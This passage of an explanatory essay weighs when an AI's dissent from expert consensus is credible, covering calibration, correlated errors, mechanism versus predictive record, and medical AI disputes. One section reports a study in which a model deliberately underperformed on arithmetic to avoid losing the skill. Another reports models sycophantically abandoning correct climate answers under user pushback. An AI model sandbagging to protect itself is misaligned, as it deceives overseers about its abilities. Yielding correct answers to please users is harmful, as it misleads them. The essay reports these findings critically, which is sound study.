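This theory mainly explains errors about rare facts, whereas a consensus usually appears thousands of times in the training text. Guessing is therefore unlikely to make a model deny that smoking causes cancer. It is much more likely to produce the details a model cites to support its disagreement, such as a trial that never took place, so an expert should look those up before arguing about the conclusion.

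### How well calibrated are the 2026 models?

Models released in 2026 differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. On the chemistry questions in *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6's average confidence and accuracy were both 83.8%. Many other models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 99% to 100% confidence but got only 56% to 72% of the questions right. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5's confidence was much closer to its accuracy.

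A gap this large between confidence and accuracy can change who is more likely to be right in a dispute. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol contradicts an expert who is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the model were right 98% of the time, as its confidence implies, it would be right in 84% of such disputes. At its actual accuracy of 82%, it would be right in 34%.

Good calibration on one kind of question doesn't guarantee it on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was so overconfident about chemistry, did well in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), with a Brier score of 0.103. This score measures the squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, and 0 is perfect. Newer models aren't always better calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than models from Google's previous generation. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026)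 tested models on filling gaps in proofs. At the highest confidence level, GPT-5.2's calibration error was under one percentage point and Gemini 3.1's was 12, and most of the models were badly overconfident.

The largest gap between confidence and accuracy appeared on questions nobody had answered. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The researchers dropped 13, mostly because they were already solved or incorrectly stated. On the other 87, the model's average forecast was 62%, but it solved 9, or 10%. Forecasting 50% for every problem would have earned a better Brier score, a measure of forecast accuracy.

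Part of this gap probably comes from selection, because a model that picks the problems it rates most promising will tend to pick ones it has overrated, as a person would. The forecasts were still useful for ranking. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. If an AI makes a hundred claims that contradict a field's accepted views, experts could sensibly check the most confident ones first while ignoring the percentages.

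### Dissent that the user induced

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points out that the people who rate answers during a language model's training tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Training on these ratings uses another proxy target, the raters' approval, in place of truth. The resulting tendency to agree with the user is called sycophancy. A sycophantic model can turn against a consensus if the user doubts it, and the new answer may sound as confident as the old one.

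In the UNESCO and UCL report, researchers challenged climate answers that 15 models had got right, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise and fabricating evidence. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. Every model abandoned some correct answers, and some endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

Press accounts disagree about what another of the report's figures, "eight out of 10", means. TechCentral.ie's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* reports that eight in ten models changed their answers. The New Indian Express' *AI models mislead on climate science, reveals UN study* reports that models failed to answer accurately in eight in ten of all cases. Global Issues reports that eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. The confusion is understandable because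 the report's own sentence, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback*, doesn't specify eight in ten of what.

Only the Global Issues version fits the other numbers. The models started at about 90% accuracy, so abandoning eight in ten of their correct answers would have lowered accuracy by about 72 points, roughly twice the drop the researchers measured. So the models gave up a little over a third of their correct answers, most of them the first time they were challenged.

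In this experiment the consensus was right and the user was wrong. But the same tendency could make a model abandon a correct dissenting conclusion when an expert objects, so an expert who talks a model out of its conclusion learns very little about whether it was true.

A user can also influence the answer without arguing, through the beliefs they present or the role they assign the model. The AI Incident Database describes a test around the 2025 climate conference in which researchers presented themselves to chatbots as people with conspiratorial or conventional beliefs. Some chatbots kept to the science with both, but others encouraged the conspiratorial users to follow climate deniers. *AI sees Climate Change as Hotter than Human Experts* (Tamang, 2025) reports that models often overestimated the impacts of climate change compared with the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, and did so more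 when told to answer as a climate scientist.

When people lead an AI to disagree with experts, its answer can look like an independent finding. In 2025, for example, four people published a paper that questioned human-caused warming and named the chatbot Grok 3 as lead author. They included Jonathan Cohler, a clarinettist with a physics degree, and the astrophysicist Willie Soon. The paper wrongly dismissed the IPCC's climate models as not credible, according to AFP's *AI-generated disinformation tactics spotted ahead of COP30* (2025).

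In March 2026 the same four and two others published a paper claiming that measurements from the Argo programme's nearly 4,000 ocean floats are too uncertain to show whether the oceans are warming. Mother Jones' *A Clarinetist, a High School Student, and Some Climate Deniers* reports that the paper's acknowledgements credit Grok, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT with much of the work, including "critical independent 'peer review'". Henri Drake, a professor of Earth system science, replied that the paper gets the reasoning backwards, because the programme's designers chose the number of floats to measure warming as precisely as they wanted.

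Several of these authors had long disputed human-caused warming, and they decided what to ask and what to publish. Grok's name on a paper is therefore almost no evidence that an AI, asked neutrally, would reject the consensus. The humans' involvement doesn't make either paper wrong, and Drake's reply is a much better reason to reject the second one than anyone's job.

Anyone shown an AI's dissent from expert consensus should ask to see the whole conversation. They can then ask the same model the question in two new conversations, once as a user who believes the claim and once as a user who doubts it. If the model's answer matches the user's view both times, the dissent came from the user.

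### When several models agree

Agreement among four chatbots is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent reviewers, because chatbots tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that on one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, pairs of models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On a larger set covering 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when different companies had built them, so the models that people are most likely to consult give the least independent second opinions.

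Suppose two models are each right on 80% of such questions, and an expert, whose errors are independent of theirs, is right on 90%. When one model contradicts her, it is right in 29% of disputes. When both contradict her with the same answer and their errors are independent, they are right in 83%. But suppose the models are both wrong on the same 12% of questions and choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases. Their shared answer is then right in only 51% of disputes, so the second model's agreement makes the case about even rather than strong.

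Polling more models may not help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to identify which one.

Repeated runs of one model provide even less independence. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed tests in which models answered each question 50 times. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs on 77% of the graduate-level science questions, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. An exploratory check found similar overconfidence in three newer Claude models. A model whose answers vary is therefore probably guessing, but one whose answers agree may be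 repeating the same mistake. Reordering the answer options helps to expose such mistakes, because part of the agreement came from an option's position in the list.

Shared errors also distort test scores when one model marks another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging less accurate models overrated them, because it marked their answers correct when they made the same mistakes it did. The answers used for marking should come from a person or a physical measurement.

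### Misleading on purpose

All these errors are accidents, but a system with aims of its own might also mislead people deliberately. Meinke and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiplication problems. It got 99% right when it had a reason to do well, but only 34% after reading documents which implied that a high score would lead its developers to remove its skill at arithmetic. The experiment was contrived, the model is now old, and scoring badly on purpose is not the same as deceiving a field of experts. Still, the result shows why a good record on low-stakes questions might not carry over to questions where a false answer would serve the system's aims. Testers can check for this by including high-stakes questions whose answers they already know, provided the system can't tell which ones they are.

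### Warning signs and tests

Human experts have some of the same faults. A doctor who trained in one hospital can misjudge another's patients, and Khaitan and colleagues note that mathematicians often spend years on problems they never solve. The doctors who blamed stomach acid for ulcers shared that error for decades. A fair comparison gives the AI and the experts the same test where possible. If a hospital tests its AI on X-rays from elsewhere, it should test its radiologists on them too. Otherwise it can't tell whether the AI is weak or the images are hard.

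| Cause | Warning sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut learning | The AI finds something that experts say the data can't contain | Use data from a new hospital, or black out the relevant part of the image |
| Proxy target | The training label is a cost, a rating or someone's opinion | Compare the AI's scores with the outcome that matters |
| Distribution shift | The patients, equipment or language have changed | Score the AI on recent local cases |
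| Guessing | The answer depends on rare details or untraceable references | Ask again in fresh conversations and look up the references |
| Overconfidence | Nearly every answer comes with 95% confidence or more | Compare stated confidence with accuracy on similar questions |
| User-induced dissent | The user already held the view, or argued for it | Read the whole conversation, then ask as a believer and as a doubter |
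| Correlated errors | The only support is other models or repeated runs | Count how often the models make the same mistakes, and check against a source that isn't a language model |
| Deliberate misleading | A false answer would serve an aim the system may have | Mix in high-stakes questions with known answers, and verify the conclusion without the system's help |

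## Knowing why against predicting well

Suppose an AI system has passed the tests for all these faults and has a better track record than the experts. The experts still reject its conclusion because they can explain why their own answer should be right, and nobody can follow how the system reached its answer. A cardiologist may know what a drug does to the heart, while the system has only found a pattern in a million patient records. Is it more reasonable to believe the experts, who have an explanation, or the system, which has the better track record?

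### A convincing explanation that was wrong

In the 1980s, cardiologists had a convincing account of how to prevent some sudden deaths after a heart attack. Survivors with many extra, early heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and certain drugs suppressed those beats. Doctors often prescribed the drugs, expecting fewer deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this reasoning. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, 27 clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987. Patients first took the drugs openly, to see whether one suppressed their extra beats. Those who responded were then randomly given the active drug or a placebo, without they or their doctors knowing which. By March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 patients had responded and entered this second stage. So the trial tested the theory on people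 for whom the first step, suppressing the beats, had already worked.

The CAST investigators' *Preliminary Report* (1989) covers an average of 10 months. Of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, 56 died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The drugs multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped using both. NEJM Journal Watch reports the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated.

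The drugs suppressed extra beats, which did predict death, but it was a mistake to infer that suppressing them would remove the danger. The beats may have been mainly a sign of a damaged heart, which the drugs didn't repair. The drugs must also have done some harm, but the investigators still didn't know how when they published their final results.

### The case for accuracy

Plausible explanations often fail in medicine. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although nearly all have a biological rationale. Some fail because of side effects or cost, so this doesn't mean nine in ten rationales are false. Treatments can also work for decades before anyone knows why. Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, points out that doctors used aspirin for a century before anyone identified how it relieves pain, and that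 general anaesthesia is still poorly understood.

If knowledge of causes is this patchy, a record of measured accuracy can be a firmer basis for belief than a theory. Suppose a hospital can choose between an opaque system that finds 90 of every 100 tumours and a system that gives readable reasons but finds 85. Both raise equally few false alarms. Choosing the readable system means missing five more tumours in every 100 to get reasons that may be wrong. A doctor's reasons may not be much better, because people often come up with reasons after making a judgement.

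In *Grounds for trust* (2019), Durán and Formanek offer a philosophical basis for relying on such a record. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that a person can gain knowledge from a computer simulation if it is reliable, meaning that it usually gives true results, even if no human could follow all its steps. They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable: checks of the program and its results, tests of whether the results hold when the assumptions change, its history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

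Durán and Formanek wrote about simulations, though they think much of their argument extends to other uses of computers. Applying it to a dispute between an AI and a consensus needs some care. Scientists usually build a simulation from equations they already accept, which gives them some idea of where it should work. A neural network has no such equations, so judgments of its reliability have to depend more on its record. The experts' knowledge is also part of what is in dispute. They can use it to check the system's data and tests, but if they call the system unreliable because it contradicts them, they violate the independence principle.

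### An accurate prediction that was dangerous to follow

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a US research project from the mid-1990s that trained several systems to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the patients at high risk and treat the others at home. The most accurate systems were neural networks, whose workings nobody could read. On one set of patients they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact about a patient a visible weight. But another system, which learned readable rules, produced the strange rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than the rest.

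Doctors consider asthma a serious danger for someone with pneumonia, but the rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die correctly described the data. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that patients with asthma probably also noticed their breathing problems earlier and sought help sooner.

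Some invented numbers show how the prediction could be both accurate and dangerous. Suppose 95% of pneumonia patients with asthma get intensive care and 5% of those die, while 25% of those who don't get it die. Their overall death rate is

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 25% = 6%.

About 11% of the patients in the study's data died, so a system that predicts 6% for people with asthma correctly rates them as low-risk. It will also score well on new patients, as long as hospitals keep treating them the same way. But if a hospital treats people with asthma at home because their predicted risk is low, about 25% will die. The figure could be higher if doctors had previously withheld intensive care only from the mildest cases.

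In the notation of causal inference, the system estimated P(death | asthma), but the hospital needed P(death | asthma, do(treat at home)). The "do" means that somebody sets the treatment, rather than observing what patients received. More records of the same kind would make the 6% more precise but would not give the hospital the probability it needed.

The project's researchers decided that the neural networks were too risky and chose logistic regression. They knew several ways to correct what a network had learned about asthma, but they worried that it might have learned similar patterns they couldn't see, perhaps about pregnant women, who may also get more aggressive treatment. Their fear was reasonable, because when Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on 14,199 patients, it associated asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with a lower risk of death.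 Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so the readable model achieved roughly 70% of their advantage in a form that doctors could read.

The doctors and the networks weren't really contradicting each other. The doctors knew what pneumonia does to people with asthma if nobody treats them, while the networks predicted what would happen to those people under the usual care. An insurer forecasting deaths under that care can use the prediction as it stands. Caruana (2022) says in a talk that the model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments.

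The doctors who prescribed the heart drugs had made much the same mistake by treating a predictor of death as a cause of it. A system trained on the records of heart attack survivors would have learned that patients with fewer extra beats were less likely to die, and someone could easily have taken that as a reason to prescribe the drugs. CAST is therefore a poor argument for trusting a predictive AI over the experts on which treatment to give.

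For opaque systems, developers can produce post hoc explanations, which estimate after the fact what influenced an answer. Critics object that these only approximate what the system did. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximations can improve users' understanding, make doctors and AI more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions. An approximate explanation would probably have been enough to show that asthma lowered a patient's score, but somebody would still have had to know how hospitals treated asthma patients to find out why they survived.

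### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI that predicts well has also learned why its predictions are right. They simulated planets orbiting suns and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict where each planet would go next. Its predictions were accurate, even for solar systems that were not in its training data.

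The researchers then gave the network a little extra training to predict the gravitational force on a planet. This should have been easy if the network had learned Newton's law, because gravity bends the orbit. But the forces it predicted were badly wrong. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one when they used a different sample of the data.

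Vafa and colleagues compare this with the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very well without knowing why they moved that way. Isaac Newton's laws explained the ellipses and also applied to problems unrelated to planets.

The experiment supports part of Duede's argument that a good record cannot by itself justify relying on an opaque model. The network's record of predicting orbits did not guarantee that it could calculate forces, but that record was still an excellent reason to believe its next prediction about an orbit.

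The failure may have had more to do with the network's design than with opaque networks in general. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that it had learned this poorly. When Liu and colleagues instead gave a transformer exact coordinates and added noise to its training data, it learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of Newton's forces.

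So an opaque network can learn a mechanism. But Liu and colleagues already knew the law they were looking for, and they limited the network's input to the latest positions because Newton's law needs only those. Scientists studying an unknown law wouldn't know which limit to choose, and they couldn't compare the network's forces with the true ones.

### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed in 2007 that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires evidence of two things. *Establishing causal claims in medicine* (Williamson, 2019) explains that, under what is now called the Russo-Williamson thesis, researchers must establish that the supposed cause and effect are correlated, even after allowing for other factors that might explain the link. They must also establish that some mechanism accounts for the correlation, though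 they don't need to know its details.

The argument for the second requirement is that a correlation can have many explanations. The effect may produce the supposed cause, a third factor may produce both, or researchers may have checked so many outcomes that one was bound to match by chance. Williamson gives the example of mobile phones, where two large studies found a correlation between heavy use and certain cancers. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) judged the evidence for a mechanism to be weak, considered chance or bias the most likely explanation, and did not treat phones as an established cause of cancer. A correlation that an AI finds in hospital records is likewise at most half of the evidence needed, because it doesn't establish a mechanism.

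Howick argues that requiring a mechanism can cost lives. In the nineteenth century, Ignaz Semmelweis found that antiseptic procedures reduced deadly infections after childbirth, but other doctors rejected his results, arguably because nobody yet had a germ theory to explain them. Howick also describes a case where a correlation and a mechanism both pointed the wrong way. Women who took hormone replacement therapy died less often in observational studies, and biologists could explain how oestrogen might protect the heart. In 2002, a randomised trial suggested that the therapy made women more likely to die of heart disease and stroke. There had been a clue in the earlier studies, because women who didn't take the hormones were also more likely to be victims of homicide. Hormones can hardly prevent murder, so the two groups probably differed in other ways. (Some researchers still think the therapy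 protects women in their fifties.)

Williamson replies that the thesis doesn't require a separate laboratory study of the mechanism. If enough good trials find a large effect, and nothing else can explain it, they also show that some mechanism exists. Illari's *Mechanistic evidence* similarly distinguishes the type of evidence from what it is evidence of. *Is causal inference just statistical inference?*, from the University of Leeds, describes a later version of the thesis, Evidential Pluralism, under which a randomised trial can count as indirect evidence of a mechanism.

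Howick thinks this is circular. If the trial has already shown that the treatment works, inferring a mechanism from that result adds nothing. He seems right about ordinary treatments, but not about claims that conflict with well-tested science. In 2000, a researcher arranged a prayer for a randomly chosen group from 3,393 patients who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996. Those patients had had significantly shorter hospital stays, years before the prayer. Howick rejects the result because of flaws in the study, such as a tiny effect and the likelihood that the researcher looked at several outcomes. Those are good reasons, but most people would disbelieve the result even if the study had no flaws, because nothing in physics allows a prayer to change the past.

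A mechanism can therefore outweigh a statistical result if it is as well tested as the physics in that example. The theory behind the heart drugs fell far short of that standard because nobody had tested its last step. Howick himself accepts that a well-understood mechanism can sometimes be enough without a trial of the treatment. For example, radiotherapy shrinks large goitres that press on the windpipe, and we can infer from little more than the mechanics of breathing that patients will then breathe more easily.

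### Three questions that need different evidence

How much weight the record and the explanation deserve depends on what people want to know.

| Question | The AI's predictive record | The experts' mechanism | A randomised trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will happen if nothing changes? | Strong evidence if the past cases were similar | Useful mainly for noticing that something has changed | Rarely necessary |
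| What will happen if we intervene? | Weak evidence if the record comes only from observation | Moderate evidence, or strong if researchers have tested every step | Usually better than either |
| What will happen in new conditions? | Weaker the more the conditions differ | Strong evidence if it is well tested and works the same way there | Strong evidence only if it includes those conditions |

If conditions stay the same, the better track record should usually decide the dispute. Suppose an AI has been right in 70% of past disputes with doctors about which patients will return to hospital within a month. The doctors can explain why the latest patient won't return, but they presumably had explanations in the earlier disputes too, so the record already reflects how much such explanations are worth. They have a better case if they know something unusual about this patient, for example that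 she has just moved in with her daughter, who is a nurse.

Even a good record of predicting what happened under the usual care is weak evidence of what will happen if we intervene. A mechanism is more relevant because it concerns what causes what, but CAST shows that an untested step in a mechanism can be wrong. A randomised trial can replace both kinds of evidence. Chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups should be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody has thought to measure. The difference between their death rates then estimates the effect of the treatment, without anyone having to predict or explain it.

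A hospital could test an AI's advice in the same way, by choosing at random whether to follow the AI or its doctors. The trial should include only the patients on whom they disagree. If they disagree about one patient in ten, a trial of all patients would give the other nine the same care in both groups, so the average effect would be a tenth as large. The number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so the hospital would have to randomise about 100 times as many people.

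The trial would also measure what doctors do with the advice. A less accurate system that doctors understand could save more lives than a more accurate one that they ignore or misuse, and accuracy scores alone wouldn't show this.

Some trials would be unethical, such as sending pneumonia patients with asthma home at random to see how many die. In such cases the doctors' knowledge of the disease deserves much more weight than the AI's record, unless that record includes enough similar patients who went without intensive care for reasons unrelated to how ill they were.

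Even a good trial may not be enough to predict what will happen in new conditions. The CAST investigators said they didn't know whether their results applied to other kinds of patients. Williamson argues that applying a result to a new population requires evidence that similar mechanisms operate there. For example, the chemical d-limonene causes cancer in male rats, but it does so through a protein that only male rats have, so IARC did not conclude that it causes cancer in people. IARC did conclude that benzo[a]pyrene causes cancer in people, without any human studies linking exposure to cancer, because the mechanism in humans was so similar to the one in animals.

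Experts can misjudge this too. In 2000, IARC lowered its cancer rating for DEHP, a chemical that softens plastics, because the known mechanism in rats and mice seemed irrelevant to humans. By 2011, researchers had found other pathways, some relevant to humans, and IARC raised the rating again.

Experts who think an AI's record won't carry over to a new setting should say which difference matters and what error they expect it to cause. For example, doctors might say that a system trained before a new drug came into use will overestimate the risk for patients who take it. The hospital can then check the system's predictions for those patients. If these are as accurate as its other predictions, the doctors' explanation is no longer a good reason to reject them.

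## Medicine: disputes whose outcome is only partly observed

To check an AI's predictions, a hospital needs to know what happened to the patients, and often it can't find out. Suppose an AI reports a blood clot in a patient's lung and the radiologist sees none. If the doctors believe the AI and prescribe blood thinners, the patient may recover because the drug worked or because she never had a clot. If they believe the radiologist and she recovers without treatment, she may still have had a clot that dissolved on its own. The doctors can treat her only one way, so nobody sees how she would have done otherwise.

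Doctors also look hardest for diseases they already suspect. A woman they call back after a mammogram soon has an ultrasound or a biopsy, while a woman they clear may have no further tests for two or three years, so cancers that the AI flagged and doctors dismissed are recorded late or never. When later events don't show who was right, researchers usually ask clinicians to decide, and the clinicians' mistakes then become part of the standard used to judge the AI.

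### Blood clots in the lungs

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists read at eight hospital sites between 2012 and 2024. The sites began using an AI to detect clots between 2019 and 2022, and 53,880 of the scans have an AI result. The average radiologist accepted 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative results, and the radiologist and the AI agreed on 96.7% of these scans. Only the AI flagged a clot on about 940 scans, and only the radiologist reported one on about 850.

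Radiologists overall went from rejecting 30% of alarms to 12% by year two, but individual rates varied widely. The median radiologist went from rejecting about 20% of alarms to rejecting none. At the 95th percentile, the rate fell from about 65% to 30% by year two, then rose to about 50% by year five. Radiologists who looked at the AI's preview image for about a quarter of its alarms agreed with 91% of them. Agreement was 81% both for those who looked at the image for 8% of alarms and for those who did so for 45%. The researchers suggest that some radiologists reject alarms because they ignore them, and others because they examine them closely. Agreement rates can't show which habit is better for patients.

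Radiologists diagnosed clots in 10.1% of scans before they began using the AI and in 10.3% afterwards. Either the AI's alarms helped them find few clots they would have missed, or its all-clears led them to drop about as many diagnoses as the alarms added.

Second scans might seem to settle who was right. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 had another within 30 days, but only 74 of those had a disputed first scan. (The study gives percentages for these patients. The counts below are the whole numbers that fit both the percentages and the reported test statistics.)

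| First scan | Patients scanned again | Both then saw a clot | Only the radiologist did | Only the AI did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI saw a clot | 26 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 17 |
| Only the radiologist saw a clot | 48 | 7 | 15 | 0 | 26 |

The 17 shouldn't be counted as wins for the radiologists, or the 26 as wins for the AI. When both had seen a clot on the first scan, both saw one again in only 36% of second scans. A clot can dissolve within 30 days, especially with treatment, so its absence later doesn't show that it was never there. The two rows also aren't comparable, because patients whose radiologist diagnosed a clot would normally have received blood thinners, while patients whose radiologist rejected the alarm probably didn't.

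The eight patients in the first row are the best evidence for the AI. They make up 31% of the rejected alarms with a second scan, whereas at most 13% of the patients whom both sides had cleared showed any sign of a clot on their second scan, so some of the rejected alarms were probably real. But eight patients are very few, and a new clot could have formed between the scans.

The patients who returned were also unusual. Only about 7% of those with a disputed first scan had a second within 30 days, and doctors presumably ordered it mainly for patients who were still unwell. The same AI and the same group of radiologists judged the second scans, so even their agreement wasn't an independent check. If the AI tends to miss clots of a certain shape, it could have missed the same clot twice in some of the 15 patients in whom only the radiologist reported a clot both times.

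Death rates do little to settle these disputes. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged, but deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% of patients before the AI was installed to 5.1% afterwards, a difference of about five standard errors. The AI may not have caused the increase, because the pandemic began soon after the largest sites installed it and the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%.

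Mistakes in disputed cases would have been hard to detect among these changes. According to the study, mortality from lung clots is above 30% without treatment and below 10% with it. Rejected alarms made up 1.7% of scans. Even if every one had been a real clot, and leaving it untreated had raised the risk of death by 20 percentage points, overall mortality would have risen by only about a third of a percentage point.

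### Breast screening

Breast screening provides better evidence because a cancer that everyone misses is often found later, after it has grown. Three studies counted cancers among disputed mammograms.

Eisemann and colleagues recorded disputes in both directions in the German programme. The software raised alerts and also tagged 59% of examinations in the AI group as normal.

de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, studied 10,889 women in and around Aberdeen. Staff read every mammogram in the usual way without seeing the AI's result. If they cleared a woman whom the AI had flagged, reviewers then looked at her mammogram again with the AI's markings. These were disputed cases in the strict sense, because each side had judged the images independently.

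*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used old mammograms from 45,602 women in London. Google's AI replaced the second human reader. When the AI and the first reader disagreed, a pair of readers arbitrated, deciding together whether to recall the woman. (One of the two centres also arbitrated when both opinions favoured a recall.) The new decisions didn't affect anyone's care, and the researchers knew which women had received a cancer diagnosis within 39 months.

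| Dispute | Women | Cancers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: radiologist cleared her, AI raised an alert | 2,233 | 204 | 9% |
| Germany: AI tagged her normal, radiologists discussed her anyway | 8,032 | 20 | 0.2% |
| Aberdeen: routine reading cleared her, AI flagged her | 1,345 | 11 | 0.8% |
| London: AI or first reader flagged her, arbiters overruled | about 4,000 | 117 | 3% |

The London row comes from the study's sensitivity and specificity before and after arbitration.

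An alert in Germany was about eleven times as likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis as a flag in Aberdeen, but this ratio is not a fair comparison of the two systems. The German software showed alerts for fewer than 1% of women, whereas the Aberdeen system flagged about 13% of the women whom routine reading had cleared. A lower threshold for flagging catches more cancers but adds many more false alarms. The women in Aberdeen had usually also passed two human readers, so fewer cancers remained to find.

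In Germany, doctors recalled 541 women after a radiologist accepted an AI alert, and 38% of them had cancer. They also recalled 1,905 women whom the AI had tagged normal, and only 1% of those had cancer. These results strongly favor the AI in both kinds of dispute, but they cover only the examinations that the AI was most confident were normal or suspicious, and they leave out any cancers in women whose alerts radiologists rejected.

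In Aberdeen, reviewers reassessed the 1,345 women the AI had flagged, and most of the reviews took 30 seconds or less. They recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. Four of those 11 had already gone through arbitration in routine screening, so the human readers had considered recalling them and decided against it. For the 1,290 women who were not recalled, the most common reason was that the mammogram had not changed notably since the last one. Three-year follow-up data, which would show how many of these women had cancer after all, are not yet available.

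### When the arbiters overruled the AI

The London study has the long follow-up that the other two lack. In it, arbiters removed most of the AI's advantage in flagging cancers that were found later. Before arbitration, either the first reader or the AI had flagged 32% of interval cancers, which are found between screenings after an all-clear, and 34% of the cancers found at the next screening. Two human readers had flagged 15% and 13%. After arbitration, the figures were 9% and 8% with the AI and about 6% for both kinds with two human readers.

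The arbiters also had good reason to overrule most flags. Arbitration with the AI spared about 3,900 women without cancer a recall, but 117 women who had cancer or later developed it were also not recalled. The arbiters were therefore right in about 97% of the cases where they overruled a flag. With two human readers, arbitration dropped about 2,400 women, of whom 56 (2.3%) had cancer, which is similar to the roughly 3% with the AI. The arbiters lost more cancers with the AI largely because they had many more flags to overrule.

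Even the flags that the arbiters rejected had predictive value. About 3% of the women with rejected flags were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months, compared with 0.6% of women whom neither the first reader nor the AI had flagged.

The AI had flagged 93 of the 117 women. Routine screening had found cancer in 13 of them, 28 had interval cancers, and 52 had cancers found at the next screening. Experts had marked the tumour's location for 84. In 36 of these, the AI had marked only the wrong place, so the arbiters could have been right to reject its marks even though the woman had or would develop cancer. In 24, it had marked only the right place. In the other 24, it had marked a cancer correctly but also marked other places or missed a second tumour.

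Some of the later cancers may not have been visible, or even present, when the woman had her mammogram. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists look back at 119 mammograms from Swiss women who later had interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 37 and nothing suspicious in 82. An AI might detect signs that radiologists can't see even in hindsight, or it might recognise women at high risk without seeing a tumour. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that the same version of Google's system detected 25% of interval cancers in a larger British collection of 115,973 mammograms. That figure alone doesn't show how many of those cancers a recall would have found.

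The records also favour the human readers. Before arbitration, the two original readers together necessarily had a sensitivity of 100% for cancers that screening detected, because routine screening could find a cancer only if one of them had flagged the mammogram. When the AI flagged a cancer that both had missed, the flag counted as correct only if the cancer appeared within the follow-up period.

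Finding more cancers doesn't prove that more women benefited. In Germany, screening with the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. More than half of the increase was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts. Some of these growths would never become dangerous, but doctors usually treat them, so nobody finds out which ones.

A randomised trial can show whether AI improves a screening programme as a whole. de Vries and colleagues cite Sweden's MASAI trial, in which AI-supported screening found one more cancer per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44% in an analysis of 80,033 women. They also cite the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, in which one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. These results support using AI in screening, but a programme can improve overall even if the AI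 is wrong in most disputes, because finding a few extra cancers may justify many false alarms that human readers can dismiss quickly.

### When the displayed prediction was wrong

Most people who are screened are healthy, whereas pathologists examine tissue from patients whom doctors already suspect of having a disease. Pathologists can often compare an early diagnosis with a later one based on more tissue.

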